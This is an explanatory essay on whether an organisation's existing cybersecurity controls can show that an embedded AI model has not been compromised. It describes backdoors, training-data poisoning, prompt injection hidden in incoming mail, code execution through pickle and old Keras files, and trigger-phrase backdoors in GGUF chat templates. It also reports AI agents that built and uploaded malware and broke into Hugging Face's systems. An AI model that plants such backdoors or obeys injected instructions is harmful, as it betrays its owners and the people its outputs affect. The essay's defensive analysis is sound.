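# Can Existing Enterprise Cybersecurity Show That an Embedded AI System Has Not Been Compromised?

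## What an embedded AI system is, and what it means for one to be compromised

An embedded AI system is an AI model that works as one component of a larger IT or physical system, together with the software, data feeds and hardware it needs. Companies and public bodies increasingly run such models on servers they already own, behind their existing protections. Smith and Ingram (2025) describe the deployed model as a software component connected to sensors, data storage and other parts in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a survey from Sandia National Laboratories in the US. They argue that conventional security assessments often miss the risks specific to such a model.

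The server that runs a model usually has a formal security approval, and it is natural to treat that approval as covering the model too. Security officials call the formal version of this control inheritance, which means counting a protection supplied by one system as protecting another system that runs on it. Whether this is justified depends on what can go wrong with a model and what each protection can be used to prove about it.

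The running example is an invented public agency that uses a document-triage assistant to read incoming mail and open tickets for the right department. The assistant is built on an open-weight language model, which means the publisher lets anyone download the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. This model has 8 billion weights, which fill about 16 GB at two bytes each. The agency's staff have added an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises the model in the agency's work. Everything runs on a server that the agency's security office has approved.

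### The parts, in the order data passes through them

The chain starts with training data, long before the agency is involved. The publisher gathered text, most of it from the public web. Such collections often run to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), as Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity*. The agency never saw any of the publisher's text. For the adapter, the agency's staff assembled a far smaller collection of old letters, each with the ticket a clerk opened for it.

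Training uses the text to set the model's weights. A program feeds the model a passage, compares its prediction of the next token with the token that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Each step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L measures the error, ∇L is its slope with respect to each weight, and η sets the size of the step. The publisher repeats this many times and then saves the final weights.

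That result is the weights file, which holds 8 billion numbers arranged in large tables, or matrices. The adapter is a second file. The common kind, LoRA, leaves an original matrix W unchanged and adds a correction, so the model computes with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many. The assistant's behaviour comes from the sum, so examining only the publisher's file misses the correction that the agency added.

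Runtime software loads both files and runs the model. It splits each letter into tokens, puts the agency's standing instructions (the system prompt) in front of them, and collects the output. The system prompt is a short text outside the weights. Whoever can edit it can change what the assistant does, so Banerjee and Aarne mention a swapped system prompt as a concern. Operators sometimes shrink the weights before use, for instance from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Smith and Ingram count this conversion as a separate attack surface. The converted file also no longer matches the original byte for byte.

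The arithmetic takes place on an accelerator chip, usually a graphics processor. The runtime copies the weights from disk into the chip's memory, and the chip computes answers from that copy. A check of the approved file on disk does not cover the copy in memory.

The inputs are letters, emails and attachments from anyone who knows the agency's address. Because the model receives the system prompt and the letter as one run of text, it can follow text in the letter as if it were an instruction from the agency, which is called prompt injection. The outputs are also text, and ordinary software converts some of it into an action, in this case opening a ticket.

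Official guidance has a word for this arrangement. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US standards institute and two US security agencies, describes an agent system as typically at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives it tools. The triage assistant is a modest agent in that sense. (The "super intelligence" of the title is ordinary AI. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US federal agencies to replace the term, although, as Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, explains, existing legal definitions stay as they are for now.)

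### Why a reviewer cannot read the behaviour

A conventional triage program might contain a line that sends every letter with the word "invoice" to the finance office. A reviewer can find that line, trace who wrote it and delete it. The assistant has no such line. When a letter arrives, the runtime turns each token into a list of numbers, and the chip multiplies these lists by a series of weight matrices to produce a probability for each possible next token. Whether the letter goes to finance depends on the combined result of billions of multiplications, and a single weight may help handle invoices, parking fines and spelling.

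Banerjee and Aarne point out that tools can flag a modification to code, but an attacker who slips chosen examples into the training data (data poisoning) changes what the model learns and leaves no obvious trace in the finished system. Even with full access to the 16 GB file and unlimited time, the agency's reviewer would see only numbers by reading it, though researchers have methods for analysing weights that may find what reading them cannot.

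### What the ordinary protections observe

Enterprise protections are the security measures an organisation applies to all its systems, whether or not they contain a model, and each measure observes something specific.

| Protection | What it observes | In the triage assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Which account asks to read, change or run something | Whether a given account may overwrite the weights file |
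| Patching | Software versions, compared with lists of known flaws | The version of the runtime and its libraries |
| Network separation | Which machines exchange traffic | Whether the server contacts anything beyond the mail and ticket systems |
| Malware detection | Files and running programs that resemble malicious code | Suspicious code inside a downloaded model file |
| File-integrity checks | Whether a stored file still matches its recorded fingerprint | Any change to the weights, adapter or system prompt on disk |
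| Logging | Events: logins, file changes, calls to other systems | Who changed the adapter, and which tickets the assistant opened |
| Supplier checks | The supplier's identity, practices and paperwork | Who published the model and what they disclose about it |

Official outlines divide the field differently. NIST (2026), in a draft security handbook for executives, groups configuration management, incident response and continuous monitoring with governance and staff training. The grouping matters less than the middle column of the table, which lists accounts, versions, connections, code, files and documents. An embedded model has all of these in common with a payroll program, and no entry in the column describes what the weights will make the model do.

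The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force, ranks strong cyber defence as the first line of defence against many, "probably most", adversarial attacks. An attacker usually needs access to the data, the model or the software, and ordinary security denies that access. The chapter adds that conventional threats frequently outweigh the new ones. It also describes attacks that don't require breaking in. An adversary can alter the scene in front of a sensor so that the model misclassifies it. An attacker could similarly target the agency's system with a letter worded to mislead the model.

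### Hashes and signatures

The "recorded fingerprint" in the table is a cryptographic hash. A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same value, and changing one bit of the file gives a value that is, for practical purposes, unrelated. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly construct a second file that has the same hash as a given file. As long as that holds, comparing two 64-character hashes is enough to check whether two 16 GB files are identical.

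A matching hash proves that the file is the same as the one somebody hashed earlier, but not that the earlier file was trustworthy. The check also relies on the recorded hash being protected, since an intruder who can replace both the weights file and its entry in the list of approved hashes will pass the check.

Digital signatures address that weakness in the list. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. To sign a file, the signer computes its hash and uses the private key to produce a signature from the hash. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the key and the file. An intruder who swaps the file cannot make a valid signature for the new one without the private key. A valid signature proves that someone holding the private key signed exactly these bytes, provided that the key has not leaked, the algorithm is sound and the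 verifier has the right public key.

Smith and Ingram recommend checksums (here, hashes) or signatures to establish that a downloaded model is authentic. An authentic model may still be untrustworthy, because a publisher can in good faith sign a model that someone else poisoned during training.

### Corruption, integrity and compromise

Showing that a system has not been compromised requires a definition of "compromised", and the literature has several. The National Academies committee found no standard definition of "AI corruption", so it defined the term as the deliberate or unintentional manipulation of a system's data, hardware or software that results in missing, inaccurate or misleading output; loss or degradation of the system's use; or exposure of hidden information from its training or configuration. This definition is broad. The committee counts fog that distorts a sensor's input,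 and on the same reading a dirty scanner in the agency's post room would corrupt the triage assistant.

Banerjee and Aarne instead define the property that an attacker destroys, which they call AI integrity. It means making sure that a system contains no "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could corrupt its behaviour or outputs. They write about frontier systems, the most capable models of their time, but the definition does not depend on size and applies equally well to an 8-billion-weight model. The dirty scanner does not count as a compromise under this definition, because nobody has modified the system.

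Banerjee and Aarne then distinguish two goals an attacker may have. Model sabotage makes the model less capable, less reliable or slower, as when a triage assistant misroutes a third of the mail. Model subversion plants behaviour in the model that serves the attacker, as when the assistant files complaints about one contractor as duplicates but routes everything else correctly. They consider sabotage relatively easy to detect through performance monitoring and benchmarks, which is plausible where somebody records the results.

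Banerjee and Aarne describe a range of subversion. The mildest form is a systematic political slant, which evaluators can find by asking about politics often enough. Backdoors are more serious. They are planted behaviours that stay dormant until a particular input, the trigger, appears. The most serious form is a "secret loyalty", where a model works towards an attacker's goals across many situations and needs no trigger. Backdoors are the main concern for an agency with a mail-sorting model, because Banerjee and Aarne regard them as already feasible and a dormant backdoor does not affect the accuracy figures that would reveal sabotage.

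The most developed vocabulary comes from NIST, the US standards institute. Its taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attackers' goals into availability breakdown (users lose timely and reliable access), integrity violation, and privacy compromise (restricted information leaks). For predictive models, it defines an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes the system perform against its intended objectives and in line with the adversary's. NIST (2026) released a draft under the same title, SP 2400-102, on 9 November. The draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, uses "SI" for AI, and is open for comment until 18 December.

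"Integrity" thus covers different things in different definitions. Suppose a letter contains hidden text that induces the assistant to mark its sender's case as urgent. The weights, training data and server are unchanged, so no modification has taken place under the wording of Banerjee and Aarne's definition. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker achieves, and they list this kind of indirect prompt injection as an integrity violation, alongside data poisoning and backdoors. Their taxonomy deliberately leaves conventional attacks on the underlying platform to other taxonomies. The agency would surely want to know about both the letter and attacks on the platform.

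An embedded AI system is compromised when someone unauthorized has changed its behavior or gained the means to change it at will. The second case includes a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet. The definition excludes accidents and incompetence, which can do as much harm but require different evidence.

### Three claims inside "not compromised"

An official who reports that the triage assistant is not compromised could mean any of three things.

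The *file claim* is that the stored files are, bit for bit, the ones the agency approved. Hashes are well suited to checking this. The claim covers the time since approval, and it must include the adapter, the runtime and the system prompt as well as the 16 GB of weights.

The *soundness claim* is that the model was free of planted behaviour on the day of approval. Most of the relevant history took place during the publisher's data collection and training runs, before the agency had a file to hash. The obvious threat to this claim is a *backdoor poisoning attack*, which NIST's online glossary describes as poisoning that makes a model perform a behaviour the attacker chose when an input follows a particular pattern.

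The *steering claim* is that no input is currently directing the model against its owner's intentions. Whether this is true can change from one letter to the next.

Each claim can be false while the other two are true. If an outsider poisons web text that the publisher later trains on, the agency may download, hash and approve the resulting model, and every later check will pass. The file claim is then true even though the soundness claim is false. If an intruder with an administrator's password swaps the adapter a month after approval, the model the agency approved was sound, but the server no longer runs it. Even when all the files match and the model has no backdoor, the letter with hidden text still causes the system to mark its sender as urgent.

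The claims also depend on one another. A finding in March that the model was sound still applies in June only if the file claim holds for the months between and the examiners examined the base model and the adapter together. When staff retrain the adapter on newer mail, they legitimately change the files, so the agency needs a new approval and a new finding of soundness.

Because of backdoors, the soundness claim depends on the inputs the system receives. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data, to plant the behaviour, and the input, to trigger it. The need to deliver a trigger might protect the owner of a closed system, but the triage assistant accepts mail from anyone, so an attacker could send it the trigger.

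## The argument that an AI component inherits the security of its host system

The agency's security office has already approved the server on which the triage assistant runs. A manager who wants the assistant in service next month might reasonably ask why anyone should start again for one more program. Written out in full, her reasoning has three premises:

1. The assistant consists of software and data on an approved host.
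2. The host's controls determine who can change that software and data.
3. Every route to compromising the assistant passes through those controls.

So if the controls hold, nobody has compromised the assistant, and the agency can trust it as much as it trusts the server.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and for ordinary software the premises are close to true. A payroll program's behaviour depends on its code and its records. Someone can submit a false timesheet, but changing the rule that turns hours into pay requires access to the server, and the server's controls govern that access. For an AI model, each premise could be false.

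The assistant is not entirely on an approved host if something that shapes its behaviour is elsewhere. For example, if a supplier runs the model on its own machines and the agency only sends letters to it, the weights are never on the agency's server. The premise can also fail if the security office approved the server before anyone proposed putting a model on it and nobody has reviewed the approval since.

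The host's controls do not determine who can change the assistant if people can change it without an account. The publisher's staff could alter the weights before the agency downloads them. A model file could contain malicious code that runs with the server's permissions when the runtime opens the file. When staff retrain the adapter on recent mail, everyone who wrote to the agency contributes to the new weights.

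The premise about every route is the hardest to establish, because one exception refutes it. A letter whose hidden text steers the model would be an exception, since the mail system worked correctly when it delivered the letter. A backdoor that arrived inside properly signed weights would be another.

If the files are on the host and the host has working controls over changes to them, the agency has good support for the file claim. The soundness and steering claims also depend on there being no route around those controls. Evidence that the server is well protected helps show whether the files have changed since approval, but it doesn't cover the publisher's training run or this morning's post.

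### How an approval carries over

US federal bodies generally approve systems through the Risk Management Framework, a NIST procedure. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a security framework from the US non-profit MITRE, lists the procedure's seven steps as prepare, categorise, select, implement, assess, authorise and monitor. The system's owners categorise it by the harm a failure would do, then select safeguards, called controls, from a NIST catalogue, Special Publication 800-53. Each control has a code, such as AC-6 for least privilege (nobody gets more access than their work requires) and SI-7 for integrity checks on software and data. Assessors examine whether the controls work. A senior official then accepts the remaining risk by signing an authorisation to operate, which covers everything inside the system's agreed boundary.

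An organisation with many systems sorts its security controls by who carries them out, so that it does not have to assess a shared control, such as a door lock, separately for each system.

| Kind of control | Who carries it out | Example for the triage assistant | What the assistant's owners must still show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | A central office, for many systems at once | Locks and guards at the server room | That the server is in that room |
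| Hybrid | A central office does part, the system's owners do the rest | A central tool compares file hashes, and the owners tell it which files to watch | That the list includes the weights, the adapter and the system prompt |
| System-specific | The system's owners alone | Tests of how the assistant routes letters | The tests and their results |

Inheritance is sound reasoning for common controls. If the lock on the server-room door keeps intruders away from the payroll system, it also keeps them away from the assistant. The reasoning can fail when someone classifies a hybrid control as a common one. Suppose the central tool monitors the operating system's folders, but nobody has configured it to monitor the folder that holds the adapter. Assessors have passed the control, and the assistant's documentation lists it as inherited, but an intruder could still replace the adapter without triggering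 an alarm.

### The Defense Department's version

The US Department of Defense's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (version 2, 14 July 2025) sets out in some detail how inheritance should work for AI. It divides an AI system into an AI model and the infrastructure layer that hosts it, such as a server or a cloud service. The infrastructure layer acts "like a security wrapper", supplying computing power and security monitoring. For some uses, the department writes, this layer "may provide inheritance to the model" (DoD, 2025).

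Authorisation follows the same division. The infrastructure layer needs an authorisation to operate, but the model does not, because DoD treats it as technology below the level of a system. Such technology goes through a lighter procedure called Assess Only, in which a team assesses the model against the relevant controls and adds the results to the host system's authorisation package. If the model runs on a small device that itself went through Assess Only, the evidence for both goes into a larger system's package. Adding a model to an already approved system "will typically not require a new system authorization".

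Those passages do not fully support the manager's argument, because DoD attaches conditions, and a model without its own authorisation still needs its own evidence. The authorising official makes the final decision on whether the model needs a new authorisation, and a change in the system's risk should lead to one. Cybersecurity teams must be satisfied that the model will not introduce unacceptable risk. The package should contain the model's source, its training background, scan results, security test results and a software bill of materials, which is a list of the components in a piece of software. DoD also wants teams to assess algorithms and data against specific controls, including SI-7, and warns that failing to do so may expose a model to "adversary injections or backdoors".

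DoD says there is "currently no one-size-fits-all answer" to how much evidence is enough. The evidence should allow an official to reasonably accept the protections and whatever risk remains. That is candid, but it leaves the official with little to calibrate that judgement against.

The agency could assemble a complete package of the listed items and still know rather little about the soundness claim for the triage assistant. The model's source identifies a publisher, and the bill of materials lists the libraries. A vulnerability scan compares those libraries with a public list of known software flaws, which is unlikely to include a backdoor in a set of weights. Test results show how the model behaved on the letters that the testers tried. Only the training background bears directly on how a backdoor might have got in, and the publisher of an open-weight model may disclose little of it.

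Divided responsibility is another weak point. DoD writes that authorising officials "are not responsible for model performance", although performance figures should inform their decisions. A planted behaviour is both a security and a performance matter, so security staff may assume that testers would notice it, while testers may assume that security staff have ruled out tampering. DoD tries to prevent this by including the test results in the security package, which helps if its readers know what to look for.

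The department also encourages organisations to reuse one another's evidence, which it calls reciprocity, and to keep models in a shared catalogue from which other teams can take and fine-tune them. Both practices save work, but DoD asks the receiving organisation to review whether the evidence suits the new use. This review is important because, without it, later approvals would rely on a weakly supported finding that the model is sound. Fine-tuning adds a further problem because it produces weights that the original assessors never saw.

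All of this is guidance that the department's components may implement as they see fit. It does not apply to systems already in operation, though DoD recommends using it when those systems are upgraded. Until then, an older system may have a valid authorisation but none of the model-specific evidence.

### The argument at its strongest

The manager claims more than she needs to. Security is mostly a matter of probability, so she could replace "every route" with "the routes that attackers are likely to use". This narrower claim has respectable support from the National Academies committee, which held that the most likely risks to AI-enabled systems come through cyber access to the AI component, meaning its data, model, software or output. The committee reasoned that an AI component is itself software that runs on data, so attackers can reach it in many of the same ways as other software. These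 include software flaws, insiders, weak networks and attacks in which an intruder with a minor account gains an administrator's powers.

Academic research on attacking models has often concentrated on something more exotic. A well-known example is the fast gradient sign method, which changes an input x into

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

L is the model's error, as in training, but the weights stay fixed. ∇ₓL is the slope of that error with respect to each part of the input, such as each pixel of a photograph. The attacker changes every pixel's value by a small amount ε in whichever direction increases the error. The photograph looks the same to a person, but the model may now classify a school bus as an ostrich. Calculating the slope directly requires the model's weights, although other methods rely on estimates made by sending the model many queries.

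Apruzzese and colleagues object to this line of research in the title of their 2023 paper, *"Real attackers don't compute gradients"*. Smith and Ingram cite the paper for the view that practical attacks on AI systems may not use gradient calculations, and again when they write that a cyber attack on the AI part of a system is often more practical than a mathematical one. The manager could add that an intruder who controls the server has simpler options than editing weights, since he can delete a complaint or open a false ticket directly.

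Suppose, for illustration, that an unprotected assistant had a 10 per cent chance of compromise over a year, and that nine-tenths of the risk came through access to the server. Perfect host controls would reduce the chance to 1 per cent, which is a large gain. An agency that tested its model carefully but left the server open would face a much higher risk.

The nine-tenths figure is a guess, though, and it must vary with the model's job. A model that reads temperature logs from the agency's own boilers is much less exposed to outsiders than one that reads letters from strangers. Attackers also adapt to what they find. Smith and Ingram make their comparison "assuming cyber access", so it ranks the options of an attacker who is already inside. An attacker kept out by the host's controls has only the routes that need no access. The better the agency's ordinary security, the less the comparison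 reveals about the attacks that remain.

The National Academies committee wanted testers to keep all their traditional security tests and add attacks on the AI component's availability, integrity and confidentiality, so it did not draw the manager's conclusion either. It also noted that an adversary may be able to manipulate the data used to retrain a model after deployment, and that testers cannot try every possible trigger for a backdoor.

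Smith and Ingram disagree with the manager mainly about what attackers want. Conventional attackers try to gain privileges, move through the network and copy out data. An attacker with cyber access to an AI system may instead want to slow the model down, flood its output with false alarms or make it less accurate. Smith and Ingram argue that traditional assessments often overlook these aims.

In the agency's case, an investigator might find that an intruder used a stolen password, see that no data left the network, and close the case without checking whether complaints about one contractor still reach the right staff. Or the response team might rebuild the server correctly but restore the adapter from a backup made after the intruder changed it.

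Smith and Ingram support their thesis with published incidents, demonstrations and their own experience. They do not count how many assessments missed something, so their "often" is an informed judgement. They also say that most frameworks for red-teaming AI (simulating attacks to find weaknesses) concentrate on the model and neglect the system around it. An agency that commissions a network test from one firm and a model test from another may therefore have no test of the account that uploads new adapters. As a remedy, Smith and Ingram point to an earlier scheme that jointly assesses the model's resistance to adversarial attack, the AI component's security against cyber attack, and its performance under contested conditions.

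### MITRE's answer

Kressel and colleagues use the same approval process that the manager relies on and examine what an AI model changes for each control. They divide an AI-enabled system into four elements: the environment (network, computing and storage), the AI platform (operating system and software), the AI model and the AI data. For each threat, they describe the concern and list the controls relevant to each element.

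The same control can require different evidence for the environment, the model and the data. To assess least privilege, for example, an assessor has to ask who can log in to the server, who can overwrite the model's weights, and who can add a letter to the folder that staff will use for the next retraining.

Kressel and colleagues identify 100 controls in NIST's catalogue as potentially affected by AI. For any of these, an existing assessment of the host system may not cover the AI component. They warn that assessors who use criteria from traditional IT systems may fail to address important AI-specific threats.

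They also reject the classification on which the manager's argument depends. They write that controls for AI services are typically hybrid, not common, whether the service runs on the organisation's premises or in a cloud. The system that uses the service has to implement all or part of each control, and its owners must work out exactly which parts they inherit and which they have to supply. "Inherited from the server" is therefore not a sufficient answer for the triage team.

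Their account of the risks that remain after the controls are in place is even more damaging to the argument. They mainly recommend access control, especially over who can write to the files, to protect a model from loss or malicious corruption. They then note that this does not deal with insiders, and that "model corruption or tampering could occur undetected". They define model poisoning to include changes to a model's code, parameters or training data, and say that the possible attacks are so varied, and so incompletely known, that some may escape notice "even with vigilant monitoring and testing". A trusted outside supplier may also have been compromised without knowing it.

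Kressel and colleagues make 36 entries, across the four elements, for controls against model exposure, where an attacker steals a model or learns how it works. They make one for model poisoning, a supply-chain control, though they treat poisoned data as a separate threat and give it eight. The number of entries is a poor measure of protection, since one good control can do more than ten weak ones. Still, the pattern fits a catalogue that offers more ways to keep information in and intruders out than to establish that a model was sound when it arrived.

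*SAFE-AI* is an expert mapping and reports no trial of whether assessors who use it catch more tampering. It supplements three of the seven steps in the existing procedure, adds questions for assessors to ask system owners, and leaves the other four steps largely unchanged. It still allows a reduced form of inheritance, in which the owners must say what they inherit.

### Where the official guidance stands

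Kressel and colleagues complained in April 2025 that NIST had not revised its catalogue to deal with AI. NIST has since been working on overlays, which adapt the standard controls to a particular technology. In an annotated outline for predictive AI, written for a January workshop, NIST (2026) assumes that an organisation already has a cybersecurity programme and has implemented the "moderate" baseline, the standard set of controls for systems whose failure would do serious but not catastrophic harm. The outline then describes what to change or add for AI.

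This is close to an official test of how much security a model can inherit from its host. Five of the eleven controls that the outline covers in detail belong to the moderate baseline. The other six include threat modelling by developers, quality metrics that a model must meet before deployment, and measures to prevent leaks of information about the model. A host can have a valid moderate approval without any of these six, in which case the model cannot inherit them.

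Even the five baseline controls need new instructions. For example, organisations already analyse the likely impact of a change before they make it. NIST observes that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour, so it extends the analysis to machine-learning libraries, containers (packaged software environments) and the data pipeline. A library update that is routine for payroll software may warrant retesting the model.

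One of NIST's two example uses is a system that screens job applicants' CVs. Like the triage assistant, it takes documents from the public. The assistant is built on a language model, so it falls under a separate volume on generative AI. NIST describes the overlays as voluntary. It also describes the security of AI systems as "closely intertwined" with that of the infrastructure they run on, so the agency's server approval is still useful.

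Progress has been slower than NIST hoped. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Victoria Pillitteri, who manages NIST's security engineering and risk management group, expected a draft of the predictive overlay that summer and one for agents by early autumn. The newest overlay document on the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, was still the January outline when NIST updated the page on 20 October. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027.

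*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a second, higher-level NIST document. It applies the Cybersecurity Framework, a general set of outcomes for an organisation's security programme, to AI. The preliminary draft, published on 16 December 2025, has three focus areas: securing the components of AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. Only the first bears directly on whether somebody has tampered with a model. Pillitteri expected the profile to appear in the summer too, and the project's page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, describes it as under development. Pillitteri said of the coming guidance, "It's not a rip and replace." The January outline is consistent with this, since it keeps the host's controls as the foundation and builds on them.

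Congress has meanwhile told the Defense Department to do more. Section 1512 of the annual defence act for fiscal year 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, gave the department 180 days to develop a cybersecurity policy for its AI systems and required a report by 31 August 2026, according to AGORA's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an August opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, says the report was to cover current practices, gaps and commercial products that protect AI while it runs.

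Section 1513 orders a security framework for companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* notes that the section sets no deadline for putting the framework into effect and requires only a status report to Congress by 16 June 2026. It also notes that the department's existing cybersecurity certification for contractors began with a similar provision in the 2020 act and took years to complete. The June date has passed, and it is not clear whether the department has published the framework. If the framework also takes years, contractors may lack a settled standard for some time on what evidence about a model is sufficient.

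### Whether the host is secure

The manager's conclusion also depends on the controls working, which she has inferred from the approval. But an authorisation records that an official accepted a risk. DoD allows an official to authorise a system with serious unfixed scan findings, provided that the official justifies the decision and the known weaknesses go into a formal plan of action. This is sensible, since few large systems would ever run otherwise. But an approved system is not necessarily secure, so the agency should read the list of open weaknesses before it relies on the approval.

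A scan for known flaws will also miss those that are not yet public. The National Academies committee warned that an adversary may know of such flaws in open-source components, and that those components may end up in the delivered system.

Discovering a flaw is generally good, because the manufacturer can't patch it until then. But a flaw discovered in October may well have been present in January. A server that passed its assessment in January may therefore have been running software with flaws that neither the assessors nor the manufacturer knew about.

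The risk to a single server depends on how many such flaws affect its software. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 become known in a year and that each independently has a 1 per cent chance of being exploited. The chance that attackers somewhere exploit at least one is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. This calculation is crude, because attackers prefer widely used products, flaws in the same product are not independent, and exploitation somewhere in the world does not imply exploitation at this agency. Even so, many small chances can add up to a large one, so the agency should continually check whether its controls still work.

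A compromised host weakens the claims about the assistant more than a sound host supports them. If an intruder gains administrator privileges, they can alter the weights, adapter, system prompt or runtime, which puts all three claims in doubt, however carefully anyone tested the model beforehand. If the host is sound, only the file claim gains much support.

A patch closes a hole from the day staff install it, but it does not show whether an intruder used the hole before then. The agency can reinstall a clean copy of the payroll program from the manufacturer. It can also download the publisher's 16 GB file again and compare the hashes. The adapter is harder to verify because the agency made it and no outside party has a copy. Unless someone stored its hash or a copy where the intruder could not reach it, staff cannot tell whether the adapter on the server is the one they trained. The safe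 course is then to train it again from letters they still trust.

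## Malicious code in model files and AI software libraries

The manager's argument is strongest for ordinary malware. Malicious code in a downloaded model or software library attacks the host, and most enterprise protections are designed to stop such attacks. How well they work here depends on file formats and on how staff install software.

### Why loading a model can run code

Some model formats can contain instructions as well as numbers. Pickle is Python's standard format for saving objects to disk, and developers have long used it for models built with PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, including one that makes Python look up a function by name and call it. Complicated objects need this instruction, but the format doesn't restrict which function can be called. An attacker can therefore add a call that runs a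 system command when somebody loads the file. Python follows the instructions in order, so a command near the start runs even if the rest of the file is damaged and loading ends in an error.

Keras, another machine-learning library, has a similar weakness in its Lambda layers, which let developers insert small Python functions into a model. Keras saves these functions with Python's marshal module, and Smith and Ingram explain that loading them can run code, as with pickle. Keras versions after 2.12 have a "safe mode" to prevent this.

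The fix has a gap because Keras still supports old models. When a current copy of the library loads a file from version 2.12 or earlier, it falls back on the old, unsafe code. An attacker can get around the fix just by supplying a file in the old format, which is called a downgrade attack. Smith and Ingram report the same problem in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. A patch report on the agency's server could correctly list the library as up to date while the server remained open to the attack. Besides patching, staff would have to refuse files in old formats or open them only on an isolated machine.

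Weights-only formats avoid the problem by leaving out instructions. A file in safetensors, the best-known of these formats, has a short header that gives the name, shape and position of each matrix, followed by the numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory, and the format has no way to specify a function to call. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the loader also rejects a file unless the matrices declared in the header exactly fill the space after it, so an attacker can't append a program after the weights. A bug in the loader could still be dangerous, as it could in any program that opens untrusted files.

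However, models usually come as a folder, and the other files in it may contain code. A configuration file can direct the loading software to Python files from the publisher, which run if the user has enabled the `trust_remote_code` option. Users who leave the option off may still be at risk. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported three flaws in the diffusers library that let a malicious model folder run code on any machine that loaded it. Nearly two months earlier, Underhill (2026), in *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution*, had described another flaw with the same effect. Installing security updates promptly is the right protection against flaws like these, and most organisations already have a process for it.

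### Malicious models on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a public site where anyone can publish a model. In early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models there that used pickle to run code. Smith and Ingram add that models using the same weakness were still appearing in early 2025, despite new safeguards. They partly blame a lack of alternative formats. That explanation is weaker now, because people usually share language models for local use in a format called GGUF.

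Some of the 2026 cases were crude. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes fake copies of the language model Qwen2 that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network at all. Anyone who asked it a question would have noticed, but the miner might already have been running by then.

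On 24 November the security company JFrog found a fake Llama model whose Python files stole passwords and keys before the software loaded any weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that an AI agent built the model and published its operator's credentials by triggering the malware on its own machine 14 seconds after uploading it. Five hours later the same account posted a second model, which had no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. The site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

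The malware sent the stolen data to Hugging Face. An organisation that blocks outbound traffic but allows connections to Hugging Face, so that staff can download models, would not have blocked the transfer. The malware could not have sent the data from a server that gets its models from an internal store and has no connection to Hugging Face.

The most inventive case involved GGUF. A GGUF file does not run Python code when loaded, but it includes a chat template, a short program that combines the system prompt and the user's message into the text the model reads. Loaders also ignore any bytes after the last matrix. On 26 November Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models, with 2,428 downloads between them. (Downloads are not people, so the number of victims may be smaller.)

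Two of the five came from an account called Mir2k. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, gives the upload dates as 22 and 24 November. After the weights, each file contained an 11.47 MB Windows program that would give the attacker remote control of the machine. The program did nothing at first, because no loader reads that part of the file. On 26 November, the attacker rewrote the templates so that each model would begin every answer with a command for the user to run. The command extracted the program from the model file and started it.

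In the other campaign, when the user's message contained a trigger phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction for an agent to download and run a script. This is a backdoor, although the weights are unchanged. The triage assistant can only open tickets, so that instruction would fail. But a different template could instruct it to file complaints about one contractor as duplicates, and any letter could contain the trigger phrase. A template is readable text, so a reviewer can find the malicious lines, which is impossible with a backdoor in the weights. The agency should read the template even if it uses safetensors, where the template is in a separate file.

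Hugging Face disabled the five models, but Faisal reported on 28 November that a copy of one was still available from Ollama, another service for distributing models. Underhill (2026), in *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, reported in July that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face's own production systems.

### The torchtriton case

An attacker can also reach the agency through the libraries its runtime needs, without tampering with a model. The best-documented early case involved the nightly builds of PyTorch, test versions for people who want the newest code.

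These builds needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch distributed from its own index. In December 2022 somebody uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, the main public index of Python software. According to PyTorch's account of the incident, the public index took precedence when a user installed a nightly build with pip, Python's standard installer, so pip installed the package from PyPI instead of PyTorch's. Security specialists call this dependency confusion. The incident affected people who used pip to install the Linux nightly build between 25 and 30 December.

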